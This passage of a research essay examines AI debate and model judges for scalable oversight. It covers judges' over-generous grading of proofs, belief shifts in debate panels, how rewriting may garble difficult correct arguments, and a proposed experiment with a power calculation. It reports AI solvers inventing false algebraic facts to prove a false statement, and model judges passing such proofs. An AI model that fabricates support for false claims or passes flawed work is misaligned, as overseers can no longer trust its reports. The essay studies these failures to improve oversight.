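The judges mostly erred by being too generous. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The harshest judge, DeepSeek-V3, failed only 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed. Formatting explained a little of this generosity, because two judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), though GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

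Some of the problems contained false claims. One asked for a proof that a network has a unique minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point) exactly when two conditions hold. One of the conditions isn't necessary, and some solvers gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but scored the solution 0.75 for refuting the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.9, deducting 0.1 for a similar reason, even though it considered the solver's insight better than the problem.

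In another case, solvers made up algebraic facts to prove a false statement. For example, they falsely claimed that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a kind of number system with an especially simple structure. Nearly every model judge gave these proofs 0.9, though the experts gave them 0.

Gonzalez and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a problem and don't report how often it occurs. The judges that marked down the counterexample also had a reason to do so that wouldn't apply in debate, where a judge decides which answer is right and the debaters haven't been told to prove a falsehood.

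Still, the counterexample lost marks because it didn't take the form the judges expected, not because it was difficult. It was the easier argument to follow, and the judges understood it. A house style built around premises leading to a conclusion could put refutations at the same disadvantage, so the rewriter's instructions should say that a counterexample is a complete argument.

### When the right answer loses

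*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured judges' beliefs before and after a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side of up to 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

That is good evidence that debate can help people, but the judges' accuracy started below chance. Dropping their first answers and guessing at random would also have raised it to 50%, so a more cautious reading is that debate brought them about 8 points above guessing.

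Most model judges had no comparable gain. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew many of the answers and had little room to improve. When told to start from a true or false general belief, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10.

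Model judges may benefit more when they need the debaters' help to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that training with a weakened judge gave almost the same accuracy as training with a standard judge when only the weakened judge read the solver's reply to its critic.

The belief experiments also had panels of judges discuss a debate. In one set of panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true general belief and others with a false one. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion.

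| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, even though they were more confident on average. This is only limited evidence of a real asymmetry, because the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence (p = 0.22). In mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often, but that difference was significant only for panels of seven.

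In the uniform panels, as in rewritten debates, every participant writes in much the same style. Wrong views did at least as well there, so a common style is probably not enough to give the truth an advantage. But this may be because the judges with false beliefs followed their instructions more stubbornly, which has no counterpart in debate with a rewriter.

### What carries over to rewriters

These are all errors by judges, and none of the studies measures how much a rewriter loses. A judge has to decide whether an argument is sound, while a rewriter can pass on errors without noticing them, as Gemini apparently did on MathArena. QEDBench's 38% is therefore not an estimate of how often a rewriter would turn a bad proof into a good one.

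Judges' sensitivity to small slips carries over most directly to rewritten arguments. Ma and colleagues describe a valid geometry proof in which o3 had mislabelled one point. The grader treated the later claims about angles and lines as unproven and gave the proof far too low a score. A rewriter could easily introduce such a slip, and a long proof has more labels to get wrong.

To decide which parts of an argument to keep, a rewriter needs some of the understanding that a judge needs. *RefGrader* (2025) notes that a model may be unable to award fair partial credit when it can't solve the problem by the method the solution attempts, even if it can solve it another way. Difficulty therefore depends on the reader as well as the argument. An argument that uses a standard tool could be easy for one rewriter and hard for another, so researchers should measure difficulty for the rewriter they plan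 to use.

The harm from garbling also depends on the judge's own errors. If a judge already accepts many wrong proofs, the correct side needs the judge to see exactly why the opponent is wrong, and a vague version of that objection may do little good. Small models that checked reasoning also flagged a lot of correct work as wrong, so a difficult correct argument can lose even without garbling.

### The missing experiment

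In a direct test, researchers would prepare a simple and a difficult argument for the correct answer to each question and for the wrong one, then pair the arguments into debates. The same judge would read some debates in the original wording and others after models of several strengths had rewritten them.

Priest's study of consumer complaints is a useful template. Priest rewrote complaints and also deliberately changed their facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, and checked that decisions still responded to those changes after rewriting. A debate version would use correct and wrong arguments in place of stronger and weaker complaints.

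Researchers need to take care with the wrong arguments, because they might unintentionally write them less well than the correct ones. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct olympiad solutions and inserted errors chosen to lose particular marks. This method keeps most of the text the same and would work for debates about whether a proof is valid. For debates between two different answers, someone would have to write the wrong case separately. Human experts should confirm which arguments are sound, because the two experts in that study agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with their grades.

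The judge's verdict should be the main outcome. Counting changes in meaning would be less reliable, since Priest's two model auditors agreed only slightly more than chance on which of the original style versions of the complaints had materially changed a fact. Another condition could use ordinary software to remove bold type and headings without rewording the arguments. If that helped the judge as much as a full rewrite, there would be little reason to risk garbling the arguments by rewriting them.

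For one rewriter, the central comparison needs four cells:

| | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct argument difficult, wrong one simple | a | b |
| Correct argument simple, wrong one difficult | c | d |

Each letter is the judge's accuracy in that cell. Difficult correct arguments lose more from rewriting if a − b is larger than c − d. For example, rewriting might lower accuracy from 65% to 58% in the first row and raise it from 65% to 68% in the second. Then a − b is 7 points and c − d is −3 points, a difference of 10 points.

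To find the sample size, suppose accuracy is near 0.65 in every cell and each cell contains n separate debates. A single verdict, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The comparison adds and subtracts four independent averages, so its variance is

4 × 0.2275 / n = 0.91 / n

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.91 / n) gives

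n = 0.91 × 2.80² / 0.10² ≈ 713

The experiment therefore needs about 700 debates per cell, or roughly 2,850 in total. Two more rewriters would add four cells and bring the total to about 5,700. A pilot that could detect only a 20-point difference would need about 180 debates per cell.

Existing debate experiments are too small to test whether rewriting hurts difficult correct arguments more than simple wrong ones. The sample size calculation for the human study in the belief experiments gave a minimum of 200 people, but it was based on a much larger effect. It used a Cohen's f (a measure of effect size) of 0.25, whereas a 10-point difference between differences is only about 0.05.

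Showing the judge both versions of the same debate would reduce the number of debates needed. A model judge can assess the second version without remembering the first. If rewriting changed the verdict in 20% of debates, about 310 debates of each kind would be enough, with two verdicts on each. The reduction would be smaller if the judge's verdicts often changed for trivial reasons. In Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money 3.8% of the time when the same complaint was written in two styles.

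The main expense would be several hundred separate questions with four good arguments each. Model verdicts are cheap, and the belief experiments collected more than 75,000 model decisions from only 200 debates on 100 subtopics. But asking a judge about the same debate hundreds of times gives a precise result for that debate and little information about others.

The experiment would show whether rewriting increases the disadvantage of difficult arguments, but not how often the correct argument is the difficult one, because the researchers would have set that themselves. To measure that, they would have to collect ordinary debates from debaters trained with the rewriter and test how well the rewriter follows each side. About 400 debates would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often the correct side is harder to follow. This would be much cheaper than the full experiment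 and could be done first. If the correct side were harder to follow only about half the time, overseers could worry less about a bias against difficult truths and concentrate on reducing garbling overall.
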